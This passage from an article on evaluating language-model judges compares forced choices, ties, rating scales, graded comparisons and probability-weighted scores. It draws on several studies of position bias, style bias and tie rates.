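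Small gaps in the grades do not prove that the judges saw no difference. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room at the top of the scale to separate them. Repeated grades for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Two averages of 50 such grades would typically differ by about 0.1 by chance alone, and the observed gaps were larger than that. Some of the wins probably reflected a small but real difference.

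GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 21 of the 29 questions, which Yagubyan interprets as a bias towards the first answer. Xu and colleagues and *BayesJudge* both found that the same model favoured the second answer. The task or the prompt may explain the difference. But Yagubyan also uses the letter A for the answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, and acknowledges that the judge may have favoured its own answers.

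Turning off random sampling lowered the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it doesn't give the judge a preference. A nearly indifferent judge just repeats the same arbitrary choice. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, which gives some idea of how arbitrary the choices were.

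The 13.6% figure is not a general error rate. It comes from two older small models by one company, and Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similarly good answers. Verdicts would presumably be more stable for pairs with an obvious winner, and newer judges might do better on close pairs too.

### When several answers are acceptable

A judge can also have a clear view that the format cannot record. For example, a rater asked whether a sarcastic comment is toxic may think that both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, depending on what "toxic" covers, but a forced choice makes the rater pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people and language models make that choice differently in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

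Developers often test a language-model judge by checking how well it agrees with people. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking both for a response set, meaning every answer the rater considers acceptable. They relate these sets to forced answers with the equation

O = F × θ

Here θ lists the share of raters with each response set, and O lists the share of forced answers for each option. F is a table of the probabilities that a rater with a given response set picks each option when allowed only one.

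Suppose 60% of raters accept both Yes and No for the sarcastic comment, 20% accept only Yes and 20% accept only No. Over repeated runs, a language-model judge accepts the same answers in the same proportions. When forced to choose, raters who accept both answers pick No nine times in ten, perhaps because they hesitate to accuse someone, while the judge picks Yes in nine out of ten runs where it accepts both.

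| Response set | Share | Forced "Yes" from people | Forced "Yes" from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Yes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Only No | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 60% | 6% | 54% |
| Total | 100% | 26% | 74% |

When forced to choose between Yes and No, people choose Yes 26% of the time and the judge chooses it 74% of the time. The judge therefore appears to disagree strongly with people, even though it shares their views. Response sets, which record every answer a rater considers acceptable, would show that both people and the judge consider Yes acceptable 80% of the time, and No acceptable equally often.

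A forced choice can also hide a large difference between a judge's views and people's. A second judge might consider only Yes acceptable in 26% of runs and only No in the other 74%, and its forced answers would still match people's perfectly. If the developer wants to remove any comment that most people could reasonably call toxic, this judge would let the comment through, while people's response sets would lead to its removal.

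No statistical method can distinguish these cases using only forced answers, because many values of θ give the same O. Guerdan and colleagues prove that recovering the response sets requires a separate option for each one. In the example, it would be enough to add "Maybe" and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

Their experiments covered 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, and nine commercial language models. For each way of measuring agreement with people, they selected the judge that scored best. They then checked how well that judge did on two practical jobs, filtering content and estimating how common a property is. Judges that did best on forced answers performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. (An earlier draft tested eight models and gave a figure of 30%.)

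When Guerdan and colleagues used forced answers to rank models on a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small second to last. When they used response sets instead, Mistral Small came first. The models also differed in how they handled answers they found equally acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often each judge would also have accepted the positive option after picking the negative one. On a task about the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from 10% to 53%.

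The study's main weakness is that it collected no response sets from people. The existing datasets contained only forced answers, so the researchers simulated which answers people would have accepted, using the range they had observed in the models. The size of the loss depends on how often people are assumed to find a second answer acceptable. When the researchers assumed this was rare, the best measure based on forced answers, which compares the whole distribution of answers rather than only the most common one, selected judges almost as well as a measure based on response sets. The 31% figure is the worst result, not the average.

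Marking every acceptable answer, as response sets require, may take more effort than picking one. But developers who already have forced answers don't need to start over. In the experiments, about 100 items with both kinds of answers were enough to estimate F and recover most of the benefit of response sets.

When a judge compares two chatbot answers, a response set would let it mark both "A is better" and "B is better" as defensible. This suits a comparison between an explanation of vaccines for a child and one for a medical student, where the better answer depends on who is asking. But a judge that doesn't know which dose of a medicine is correct might also mark both, so response sets don't distinguish a vague criterion from missing evidence unless the instructions do.

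### What a forced answer can still reveal

A forced choice between two similar answers can still be useful, because it can reveal a preference too weak for the judge to mention otherwise. Suppose a new version of a chatbot is slightly better than the old one, and judges pick its answers 55% of the time. Any single verdict is close to a coin toss, but over 400 independent comparisons the new version would be expected to win 220, two standard errors above an even split. If the judges had been able to call most of these pairs equal, the developer might have missed the improvement. People often prefer one of two answers they gave the same grade, as the HelpSteer2 judges showed.

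A style bias worth 0.2 also produces a 55% win rate. Defenders of forced choice can reply that developers don't have to rely on a single verdict, because repeating the question and swapping the order of the answers expose many arbitrary verdicts.

| What decides the verdict | Repeated in the same order | Repeated with the order swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Clear difference in quality | Same answer wins | Same answer wins |
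| Chance | Winner varies | Winner varies |
| Strong position bias | Same answer wins | The other answer wins |
| Strong style bias | Same answer wins | Same answer wins |

In Yagubyan's results, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. On average, it took three runs to reach 90% agreement and eleven to reach 95%. For the unstable half of the questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 didn't reach 95% on the hardest ones. A developer could start with a few runs in each order and add more only for pairs where the verdict changes. Repeating the question works less well with human judges, because they may remember their first answer, so one would normally ask different people.

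However, the number of runs measures only how quickly the verdict settles. Yagubyan compared each judge with its own majority rather than with a correct answer, so a judge that always favours elaborate answers would score perfectly, and swapping the order of the answers would not reveal this bias either.

Detecting that bias requires pairs that differ in style but not in content. Xu and colleagues wrote terse and elaborate versions of the same content and had judges compare them. Since the two versions are equal in quality by design, any consistent preference for the elaborate one must come from its style. Unlike ordinary comparisons, these pairs made it possible to estimate the style term from the data, and adding more pairs made the estimate more precise.

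## Rating scales: how many levels the judge really uses

A judge who prefers one of two answers may still give both the same rating, whereas a forced choice can record a preference the judge doesn't have.

To turn ratings into a preference, the developer subtracts one grade from the other. If answer A gets 5 out of 7 and answer B gets 4, A wins by one point. If both get 5, the pair is a tie. Subtraction cancels out a judge's general leniency, because giving every answer an extra point doesn't change the gap between A and B. But if the judge gives the same grade to two answers of different quality, subtraction can't recover the difference.

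### The effective number of levels

Suppose a judge grades a large set of answers from 1 to 4. It gives a 1 to 5% of the answers, a 2 to 15%, a 3 to 50% and a 4 to 30%. The chance that two answers picked at random both have a 1 is 0.05 × 0.05, and the other grades work the same way. Adding them up gives the chance of a tie:

0.05² + 0.15² + 0.50² + 0.30² = 0.365

The effective number of levels is 1 divided by the chance of a tie, or about 2.7 here. If the judge had used all four grades equally often, the chance of a tie would be 0.25 and the effective number would be 4. This judge's four-point scale therefore separates answers less well than a three-point scale with equally common grades would.

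Counting the different grades that appear in the data is a poor measure of how many levels a judge really uses, because a grade used once counts as much as one used a thousand times. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) started with such a count and then replaced it with the share of pairs that tied. In that study, a language model graded attempts to reproduce tables. When a separate similarity measure showed a clear difference between two attempts, the judge still gave them the same score 42.2% of the time on one dataset and 23.6% on another.

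*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports an extreme case. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked Thai bar exam essays on a scale with half-point steps, but in one part of the study all 15 of its marks were either 3.5 or 7.5. It justified them with coherent legal analyses, so the problem seems to be how the model used the scale, not how it read the essays.

### The same answers in five formats

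Developers often have a language model judge a large set of answers and then train a new model on the best ones. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) tested how much the judging format matters in this process. They took 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and had three language models judge all of them in five formats.

Three of the formats were ratings: accept or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, and a score from 0 to 100. The other two were comparisons with five possible verdicts, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". One compared each answer with a fixed, fairly good answer to the same prompt. The other, a tournament, compared every pair of answers to a prompt once and scored each answer by its average chance of winning.

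The ranges in this table cover the three judges.

| Format | Chance that two random answers tie | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
| 1 to 5 | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0 to 100 | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |
| Against a fixed answer | 26–37% | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% |
| Tournament | 4–7% | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% |

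The 0–100 scale has about twenty times as many grades as the 1–5 scale but only two to three times as many effective levels. No judge used more than 37 of the 101 numbers, and between 75% and 99.6% of the scores were multiples of five. The DeepSeek judge gave 70% of the answers a score of 85, 75, 65 or 45. Gondara and colleagues also used a measure that gives less weight to the most common scores. It gave between 9.1 and 12.4 levels, which is why they describe the 0–100 scale as having 7 to 12 effective levels.

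The last column matters most for choosing training data, because when several answers share the top score, the developer has to pick one at random. With accept or reject, answers tied for the top score on more than three quarters of the prompts.

The rating format explained 97% of the variation in how often scores tied, and the choice of judge explained less than 1%. Some of this is arithmetic, since a judge with two options must give tied scores to at least half of all random pairs. But every judge also left part of the 0–100 scale unused.

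More levels don't make a judge more accurate. The tournament had by far the fewest ties, yet its top answer was also the best according to GPT-4's earlier scores on only 38–54% of prompts. The 0–100 scale managed 54–62%, and a random pick would manage 36%. (These reference scores came from a model that was itself scoring answers, which may favour the rating formats.)

Position bias explains at least part of the tournament's poor result. When Gondara and colleagues swapped the order of some answers, the DeepSeek and Qwen judges slightly favored the second answer, while the Nemotron judge strongly favored the first. Nemotron picked a winner more than half the time when comparing an answer with itself. The tournament never swapped the order, so whichever answer came first in the dataset was always answer A. On prompts with four answers, Nemotron picked the first one 67.5% of the time and DeepSeek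 picked the last one 44.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A tournament that showed each pair in both orders might have done considerably better.

The researchers then trained 66 small models to test whether the format affected the result. For each format, they kept the answer DeepSeek scored highest for each prompt and trained on the top 10%, 25% or 50% of those answers. They trained other models on random answers, the longest answers or the full set. Four other language models judged the trained models on 300 new prompts.

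Choosing answers with a judge helped. At the 50% level, models trained on answers chosen with 1–5 ratings scored 5 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained on random answers, depending on the evaluating judge. But no format beat another under more than one of the four judges, even though the data chosen under each format was very different. At the 10% level, the answers chosen under two formats overlapped by only about 2% on average.

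The formats may still differ in quality. The experiment couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than about 3 to 5 points, and its margins of error allow for differences of at least 6. The accept-or-reject format also did worse than the 1–5 scale in all 12 comparisons, though nearly all of these gaps were small enough to be chance. All the training data came from one judge, so the experiment can't show whether the format matters more when the judge is weak.

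### Why tau-b flatters coarse scales

Researchers often check a judge by measuring how well its ranking agrees with a reference ranking, commonly with Kendall's tau. Its two main versions, tau-a and tau-b, both take the number of pairs that the judge and the reference put in the same order and subtract the number they put in opposite orders. Tau-a divides the result by the total number of pairs. Tau-b multiplies the number of pairs the judge doesn't tie by the number the reference doesn't tie, then divides the result by the square root of that product, which is smaller than the total number of pairs if there are ties.

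Gondara and colleagues give an example with three answers. The reference ranks a above b and b above c, while the judge accepts a and b and rejects c. The judge orders two pairs correctly and ties the third, so tau-a is 2/3, or about 0.67. Tau-b is 2/√6, or about 0.82, because the judge separates two pairs and the reference separates three. Yet a developer who wants the best answer still has to choose between a and b at random.

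Breaking the tie with a coin flip would put a and b in the right order half the time and the wrong order half the time, so on average the pair would add nothing. Tau-a likewise counts a tied pair as zero. Tau-b partly removes the pair from the calculation, so a judge loses less by tying a pair than by risking an error on it.

The two measures put DeepSeek's ratings in opposite orders:

| Format | Tau-b | Tau-a | Top answer matches the reference |
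|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 0.548 | 0.222 | 50.5% |
| 1 to 5 | 0.527 | 0.344 | 58.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.515 | 0.384 | 60.7% |

The accept-or-reject format looks best when measured by tau-b, although it was the worst of the three at finding the best answer. Tau-b is less misleading for a developer who only wants to throw out bad answers, because ties among the good ones then do little harm.

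The choice of measure may also explain why studies recommend different scales. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that language models agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5. It used the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar two judges' grades are. A scale can do well on that measure and still produce too many ties to pick a winner.

Scores on different scales aren't interchangeable. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) had 17 models grade on a 1–5 scale and on a shifted range of numbers, then converted both sets of scores to a common scale. The converted scores differed by an average of 3.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 56.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. A developer who changes the range for a judge like Llama 3.1 8B can't compare new scores with old ones.

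### Rating compared with direct comparison

Two answers to the same prompt are often of similar quality, so they tie more often than two random answers from a large set. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The answers came from closely related models. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied, which works out to about 1.5 effective levels within a prompt.

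Landesberg measures how much these scores help with choosing the best answer. Suppose the four answers to a prompt are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick is worth 0.74 on average, and a perfect pick is worth 0.90. If a judge's picks are worth 0.78 on average, the judge has achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over random picking. Landesberg calls this fraction "recovery".

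GPT-5's scores had a recovery of 21.0%, although their correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, which many developers would find acceptable. The correlation was that high mainly because some prompts had worse answers than others, and both sets of scores reflected this. Differences between prompts don't help with choosing between answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27.

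Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly, with ties allowed, to test whether it could detect differences that its scores didn't show.

| | Subtracting scores | Comparing directly |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference on untied pairs | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 3,662 of these pairs, although the reference preferred one. When it compared the answers directly, it picked a winner in nearly all of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. It could therefore tell many of the answers apart even though it had scored them equally. Its comparisons were right 66.3% of the time when the gap in quality was small and 94.1% when it was large. These percentages are somewhat too high because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, but GPT-5 judged the same pairs in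 both formats.

Comparing didn't help in every test. In a smaller experiment with four answers per prompt, the judge compared all six possible pairs. Recovery fell from 26.2% with ratings to 12.3% with comparisons for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5, while comparing used at least twice as many tokens. These results are uncertain because they come from only 100 and 40 prompts. Recovery with GPT-5's ratings was also far higher here than in the main experiment, where it was 21.0%, so it evidently depends a lot on the set-up. Comparing may help stronger judges less, since GPT-5.2's ratings reached 69.4% recovery on a sample of 500 prompts.

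In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) compared the formats on a task where a program calculates the true result. Two Google models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, read descriptions of attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. They scored each description from 0 to 10, compared descriptions two at a time, or ranked a whole group. The table shows how often they ordered a pair correctly, with a tie counting as half right.

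| Judge | Scoring | Comparing two | Ranking a group | Ties when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% | 64.3% | 47% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% | 65.7% | 50% |

The stronger model was slightly better at ranking but slightly worse at scoring. Its scores clustered at 9, which it gave to 731 of the 2,046 descriptions, and 0, which it gave to 274. When it ranked the descriptions, it tied only 2.7% of pairs.

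Ties don't explain the whole difference. If a tie counts as half right, Flash's scores must have been correct on about 61% of the pairs they didn't tie. Its rankings were correct on 66% of all pairs, including those its scores tied.

Comparing and ranking were 10 to 15 points more accurate than scoring when one attempt was clearly better. When the results were nearly equal, every format was close to chance. A comparison still tends to produce a winner on such pairs, but that winner means very little, and a tie would better describe what the judge knows. Close pairs aren't always near chance, though. GPT-5 reached 66.3% on small gaps in Landesberg's experiment, so a developer can't assume in advance whether ties hide a usable preference.

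The task itself partly caused the low accuracy in Yu's experiment. Some spacecraft were standing still on both legs, but the program withheld their landing bonus because their engines were still firing slightly. Nobody had told the judges about that rule.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

In an early study of this problem, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people and GPT-3.5 Turbo rated answers from 1 to 7 and also compared them in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The preferences implied by the ratings didn't match the comparisons for about 60% of pairs, though a breakdown shows milder inconsistency than that figure suggests.

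| Ratings and comparisons | GPT-3.5 Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format only | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

In most mismatches, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one in about 62% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's pairs and 66% of the human pairs.

Some disagreement would have occurred even without a change of format. One person's comparisons matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time. The researchers also recorded "equal" if GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, so some of its ties come from position bias.

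Judges seem to pay attention to different things when they rate answers than when they compare them. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated the answers marked the denser one down for being dense and not following the instructions. Comparing answers can also draw attention to features that have little to do with quality.

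Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each model picked the best of 64 answers to new prompts, and people judged the picks against answers from a reference model. When people judged by comparing, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over a random pick, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were about 4 and 5 points, respectively. The second difference is too small to mean much, but the first suggests that a developer who trains and tests in the same format may overestimate how much a model has improved.

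### When extra decimals carry information

Comparing every pair soon takes a lot of computation, since eight answers form 28 pairs. Getting finer scores out of the ratings also avoids ties and takes less computation.

A language model assigns a probability to each grade before it writes one. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 4 with a probability of 90% and a 5 with 10%, and gives answer B a 4 with 60% and a 5 with 40%. The most likely grade is 4 for both, so they tie. The average grade, weighted by probability, is 4.1 for A and 4.4 for B, so B scores higher.

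*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared these averages with the most likely verdict, using four language models and two sets of human-labelled pairs. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The gains were especially large on reasoning questions, where averaging raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's ratings from 64.8% to 81.9%.

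They also tested whether the decimals alone meant anything. They rounded each average to the nearest whole grade, took the pairs that now tied, and checked how often the better answer had the higher unrounded average.

| Judge and scale | Pairs tied after rounding | Decimals pick the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 1 to 9 | 16% | 67% |
| GPT-4o, 1 to 99 | 3% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1 to 9 | 26% | 64% |
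| Llama 3.1 8B, 1 to 99 | 7% | 61% |

The decimals carried useful information for both models on the nine-point scale, but on the 99-point scale GPT-4o's decimals were hardly better than chance, because the whole numbers already contained nearly all the information. Developers can run the same check on their own judge with a few hundred labelled pairs.

A longer scale didn't help GPT-4o when the researchers used its most likely grade. Ties rose slightly, from 17% on the nine-point scale to 20% on the 99-point scale, presumably because the model kept giving the same few numbers.

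Averaging over probabilities works less well if the judge reasons before grading, because the reasoning makes it seem more certain than it is. When Wang, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o write an explanation first, the spread of its ratings fell by more than half. Developers can instead run the whole judgment several times and average the grades. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) averages eight grades per answer, all generated in a single request.

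In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how such repetition affects ties. They trained a language model to write a critique of an answer and then score it from 0.0 to 10.0. With one score per answer, 8.2% of pairs tied. Averaging two scores reduced this to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced it to 0.47%. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 77.2% with one score to 79.6% with two and 81.4% with eight.

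Breaking ties can account for at most about 3.9 points of that 4.2-point improvement. Averaging eight scores removed ties from about 7.7% of pairs, and a tie had already counted as half right, so getting all of these pairs right would add only half that percentage to accuracy. Averaging must also have corrected some pairs that a single noisy score had put in the wrong order.

Reducing ties doesn't always improve the judge's choices much. When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but the judge's accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Scoring each answer once, then rescoring only the top two if they were close, achieved most of that gain, reaching 51.0% with 7.7 requests per prompt instead of 20.

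Another of Landesberg's tests shows how easily an irrelevant feature can break ties. Adjusting the scores for answer length raised recovery by 2.6 points on average, but the scores then matched the reference less often on which answer was better.

Probabilities can also look more precise than they are. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) recorded how likely three models were to answer "yes" when they checked solutions to maths problems. Between 68% and 96% of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. On one set of problems, one model's 4,883 probabilities took only 418 different values. A developer who ranks solutions by these probabilities still has many ties to break, and the difference between 0.9991 and 0.9993 may be meaningless.

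Probability-weighted average scores can be used alongside the original grades. *JudgeMoE* (2026), a method for combining several judges, reached a mean rank correlation of 0.37 with both, compared with 0.26 with the grades alone and 0.31 with the weighted scores alone.

### Comparisons that record how much better

The people who judged answers for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset could mark one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other. A plain forced choice would have recorded all three as the same win.

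The grades let developers decide later what to do with weak preferences. Song and colleagues removed every pair in the dataset with one of the two lowest preference scores, which they describe as "slightly better". Their 8-billion-parameter model then averaged 72.9% accuracy on two benchmarks, compared with 70.7% when trained on the full dataset. They suspect that many of the weak preferences were noise, which fits the evidence that arbitrary choices are most common on close pairs. But the filter also removes any small differences that judges saw correctly.

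Graded comparisons, like ratings, have fewer effective levels than options. When the judges in *The Format is the Filter* compared answers with a fixed one, the five possible verdicts gave only 2.7 to 3.9 effective levels. One judge's "slightly better" may also be another's "better".

Asking a language model how much better one answer is can make it worse at picking the better answer. Wang, Zhang and Choi had Llama 3.1 8B compare answers after reasoning first. Its accuracy on one test set was 74.2% with two options, 73.2% with three, which added a tie, and 70.0% with five, which also separated "better" from "much better". Exact ties are unlikely to explain the drop, because they averaged over the model's probabilities.

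*ResponseRank* (2025) tested whether the time people take to answer can show how strongly they prefer one answer over another, without asking them. It used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of answers and marked their preference as slight or clear. Response time was a poor guide. The judges also had to fill in reasons and other ratings, which may have hidden any link between response time and preference strength.

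## When a tie is allowed

Some judges almost never use a tie option, while others use it for answers that people can easily tell apart. A tie in a dataset may also come from a calculation rather than from a judge who called the answers equal.

### Three sources of ties

A judge can declare a tie by choosing "equally good" instead of A or B. A developer can infer a tie from scores when the two match or differ by less than some threshold. A developer can also ask for the same comparison twice, swap the order of the answers the second time, and record a tie if the judge then prefers the other answer.

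What a tie means depends on the judge's instructions. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested judges on text, images, video and audio. Their prompt has the judge use the same letter when two answers are equal and when it cannot decide, so a tie can mean either. They also tell the judge to "try to avoid giving a "tie" preference and be as decisive as possible". A judge that follows this instruction will name a winner for some pairs it considers equal.

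When ties are inferred from scores, the developer has to choose how close two scores must be to count as a tie. In 2023, Daniel Deutsch and colleagues proposed a way to choose this threshold, called tie calibration, for programs that score machine translations. These programs give nearly every translation a slightly different score, so without a threshold they could almost never match a person who called two translations equal. Tie calibration tries many thresholds and keeps the one at which the scores agree with people most often.

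Suppose a reward model scores five pairs of answers, and the scores within each pair differ by 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5. People call the two closest pairs ties and agree with the model's winner on the other three. Without a threshold below which a difference counts as a tie, the model matches people on three pairs. With a threshold of 0.35, it matches them on all five. With a threshold of 1, it matches them on only three, because it counts as ties two pairs where people preferred one answer.

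Jin and colleagues score reward models this way and report the accuracy at the best threshold. This slightly overstates their accuracy in use, since a developer who must set the threshold in advance will rarely pick the best one. The best threshold also depends on how many ties the data contain, so it may not suit a new dataset.

### Why a reversed verdict is not a clean tie

Ties from reversed verdicts depend on the judge's position bias as well as on the answers. Suppose a judge always gives its most likely verdict, and answer A is better by 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If the bias towards the first answer has a weight of 0.2, the judge picks A in both orders. If the bias has a weight of 1, the judge picks whichever answer comes first, and the developer records a tie. The size of the position bias therefore sets the threshold for a tie. A judge without position bias would hardly ever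 produce such a tie, even for two answers it found almost equal.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) separates ties caused by the order of the answers from ties caused by the wording of the prompt. When the judge Gemma's verdicts across two orders and two prompts split evenly, the cause was nearly always the order, which explained 232 of 240 ties at one sampling setting and 245 of 250 at the other. When the researchers pushed Gemma towards the answer shown first, without changing the answers, the share of votes that ended in a tie because whichever answer came first won rose from 5.89% to 14.32%.

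In the same study, position ties on 360 items rose from about 12% of votes with random sampling to 27% without it. This makes sense because, without sampling, a judge that leans slightly towards one position will choose it every time. A developer who turns off sampling to get reproducible verdicts may therefore get more ties.

Reversals still carry some information about quality. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), language models judged which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. Depending on the model, swapping the order of the passages reversed the verdict on roughly 24% to 45% of pairs, and reversals were more common when the passages were closer in relevance. When a model chose the same passage in both orders, it was rarely wrong. But the passages in these pairs did differ in relevance, so a reversal counted as a tie meant that the model had failed to detect a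 difference.

### Judges that rarely declare a tie

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges use a tie option when two answers should tie. They assembled 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules that a program can check, such as the number of paragraphs. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three rules, then rewrote it to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without breaking any of them. The judges had to consider only the formatting rules, so the correct verdict was always a tie.

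When the judges compared the two versions, they declared a tie on only 2.4% to 7.3% of pairs, although the prompt allowed ties and included an instruction to ignore length. When they rated each version separately on a scale from 1 to 7, the two ratings were equal for 84.6% to 93.2% of pairs.

The high tie rate for ratings is less impressive than it looks. Both versions followed every rule, so a judge could give both a 7, and a judge that gave everything a 7 would have done even better. (The researchers describe the ratings as averages weighted by probability, which would rarely match exactly, so they presumably rounded them first.)

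Another of their tests partly answers this objection. The judges saw one answer that followed all the rules and another that broke one, two or three of them. Ratings were about equally accurate at identifying the better answer whether or not the worse one sounded assertive, but comparisons became much less accurate when an assertive answer broke one or two rules. The ratings could therefore reflect at least some real differences without being affected by tone.

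Tripathi and colleagues also tested ordinary chatbot answers from MT-Bench. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, had a language model rewrite the losing answer in one of the three tones, and asked the judge again. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of comparisons but only about 9% of ratings. The effect was similar for all three tones and for small and large judges. The researchers told the rewriting model not to change the facts, even wrong ones. Some rewrites may still have made an answer clearer, which would be a fair reason for the judge to change its verdict.

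These results seem to contradict Landesberg's, where GPT-5 did better when comparing than when rating. Much of the contrast is due to the different pairs the studies used. Comparing brought out small differences, which in Landesberg's pairs were often in quality, whereas Tripathi and colleagues had made sure theirs were in style. Both studies allowed ties, but the judges rarely chose them.

Tripathi and colleagues used Llama and Qwen models from 2024, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, as judges. Newer models tie more often, but not consistently. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, built pairs of answers with the same content, except that one answer in each pair also had source labels and other marks of citation that added no facts. When the prompt asked only for the better answer or a tie, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied on 48.8% of these pairs and DeepSeek V4-Flash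 on 52.5%. GPT-5.5 tied on only 14.2% and chose the answer with citations on all the rest.

Claude and DeepSeek declared a tie every time when the two answers were identical and had no citations. They could use the option, but a cosmetic difference often stopped them. The result depended heavily on what the extra text was. When it was padding instead of citations, all three judges picked the shorter answer on more than 90% of pairs. The plain prompt hadn't told the judges to ignore presentation, so these choices were not necessarily all mistakes.

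### Prompts that produce too many ties

The obvious remedy is to tell the judge to ignore citations and polish. Zhao and colleagues tested what else this instruction changes, using 100 pairs of answers. Both answers in each pair reached the same correct conclusion, but only one gave all the evidence for it. The incomplete answer always had the citations. One question asked where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers said Coahuila, in Mexico, but one omitted the evidence connecting the Black Seminoles with the group living there. Two people who judged the pairs independently both preferred the complete answer in 91 of them.

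The researchers wrote five prompts, from a plain request to a very strict one. The table shows how often each judge picked the more complete answer. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

| Instruction to the judge | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 99.5% |
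| Ignore citations, length and polish by themselves | 99% | 91% | 82.5% | 97% |
| Judge correctness first, then support | 99% | 71.5% | 79% | 43% |
| Declare a tie if the final answers are equally correct | 2% | 11% | 15% | 52% |

The prompt in the last row instructs the judges to declare a tie even if one answer has better support. Most of them did so, so the result is not really a failure of the judges. Zhao and colleagues call the prompt a stress test and don't recommend it.

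The row above it is more worrying, because that prompt explicitly lets the judge use missing support to break a tie. Claude and DeepSeek still called a tie on more than a fifth of the comparisons, and Gemma on more than half. The effect also varies with the task. On 50 finance questions where the worse answer skipped a step of the calculation, the same instruction left Claude at 94% but DeepSeek at 46%.

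These ties also had little to do with how close the answers were. Under the correctness-first prompt, Claude gave a tie on 42% of the pairs. People had also seen a tie in only 12% of those, compared with 9% of all pairs, so Claude's ties matched people's hardly better than random ties would have. For DeepSeek, people had also seen a tie in 15% of the pairs it tied.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of tie. On pairs with the same content, a tie is correct. On pairs so close that people mostly call them equal, a tie reflects reasonable uncertainty. They tested this second kind with another 100 pairs, in which one answer was only slightly more specific. People saw a tie in 96% of them, and the three commercial judges tied on 93% to 99.5% under the two prompts in the middle of the range. On pairs where people agree that one answer is better, a tie loses information. A developer can't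 tell from the overall tie rate which kind a judge is producing, so testing a judge requires some pairs that people have already compared.

A mild instruction provided most of the benefit. When the two answers differed only slightly, GPT-5.5 chose the less specific one 50.5% of the time under the plain prompt, apparently because that answer had citations. Warning the judge not to prefer an answer just because it looked cited reduced this rate to zero for all three commercial judges. On pairs with a real gap, the warning lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points.

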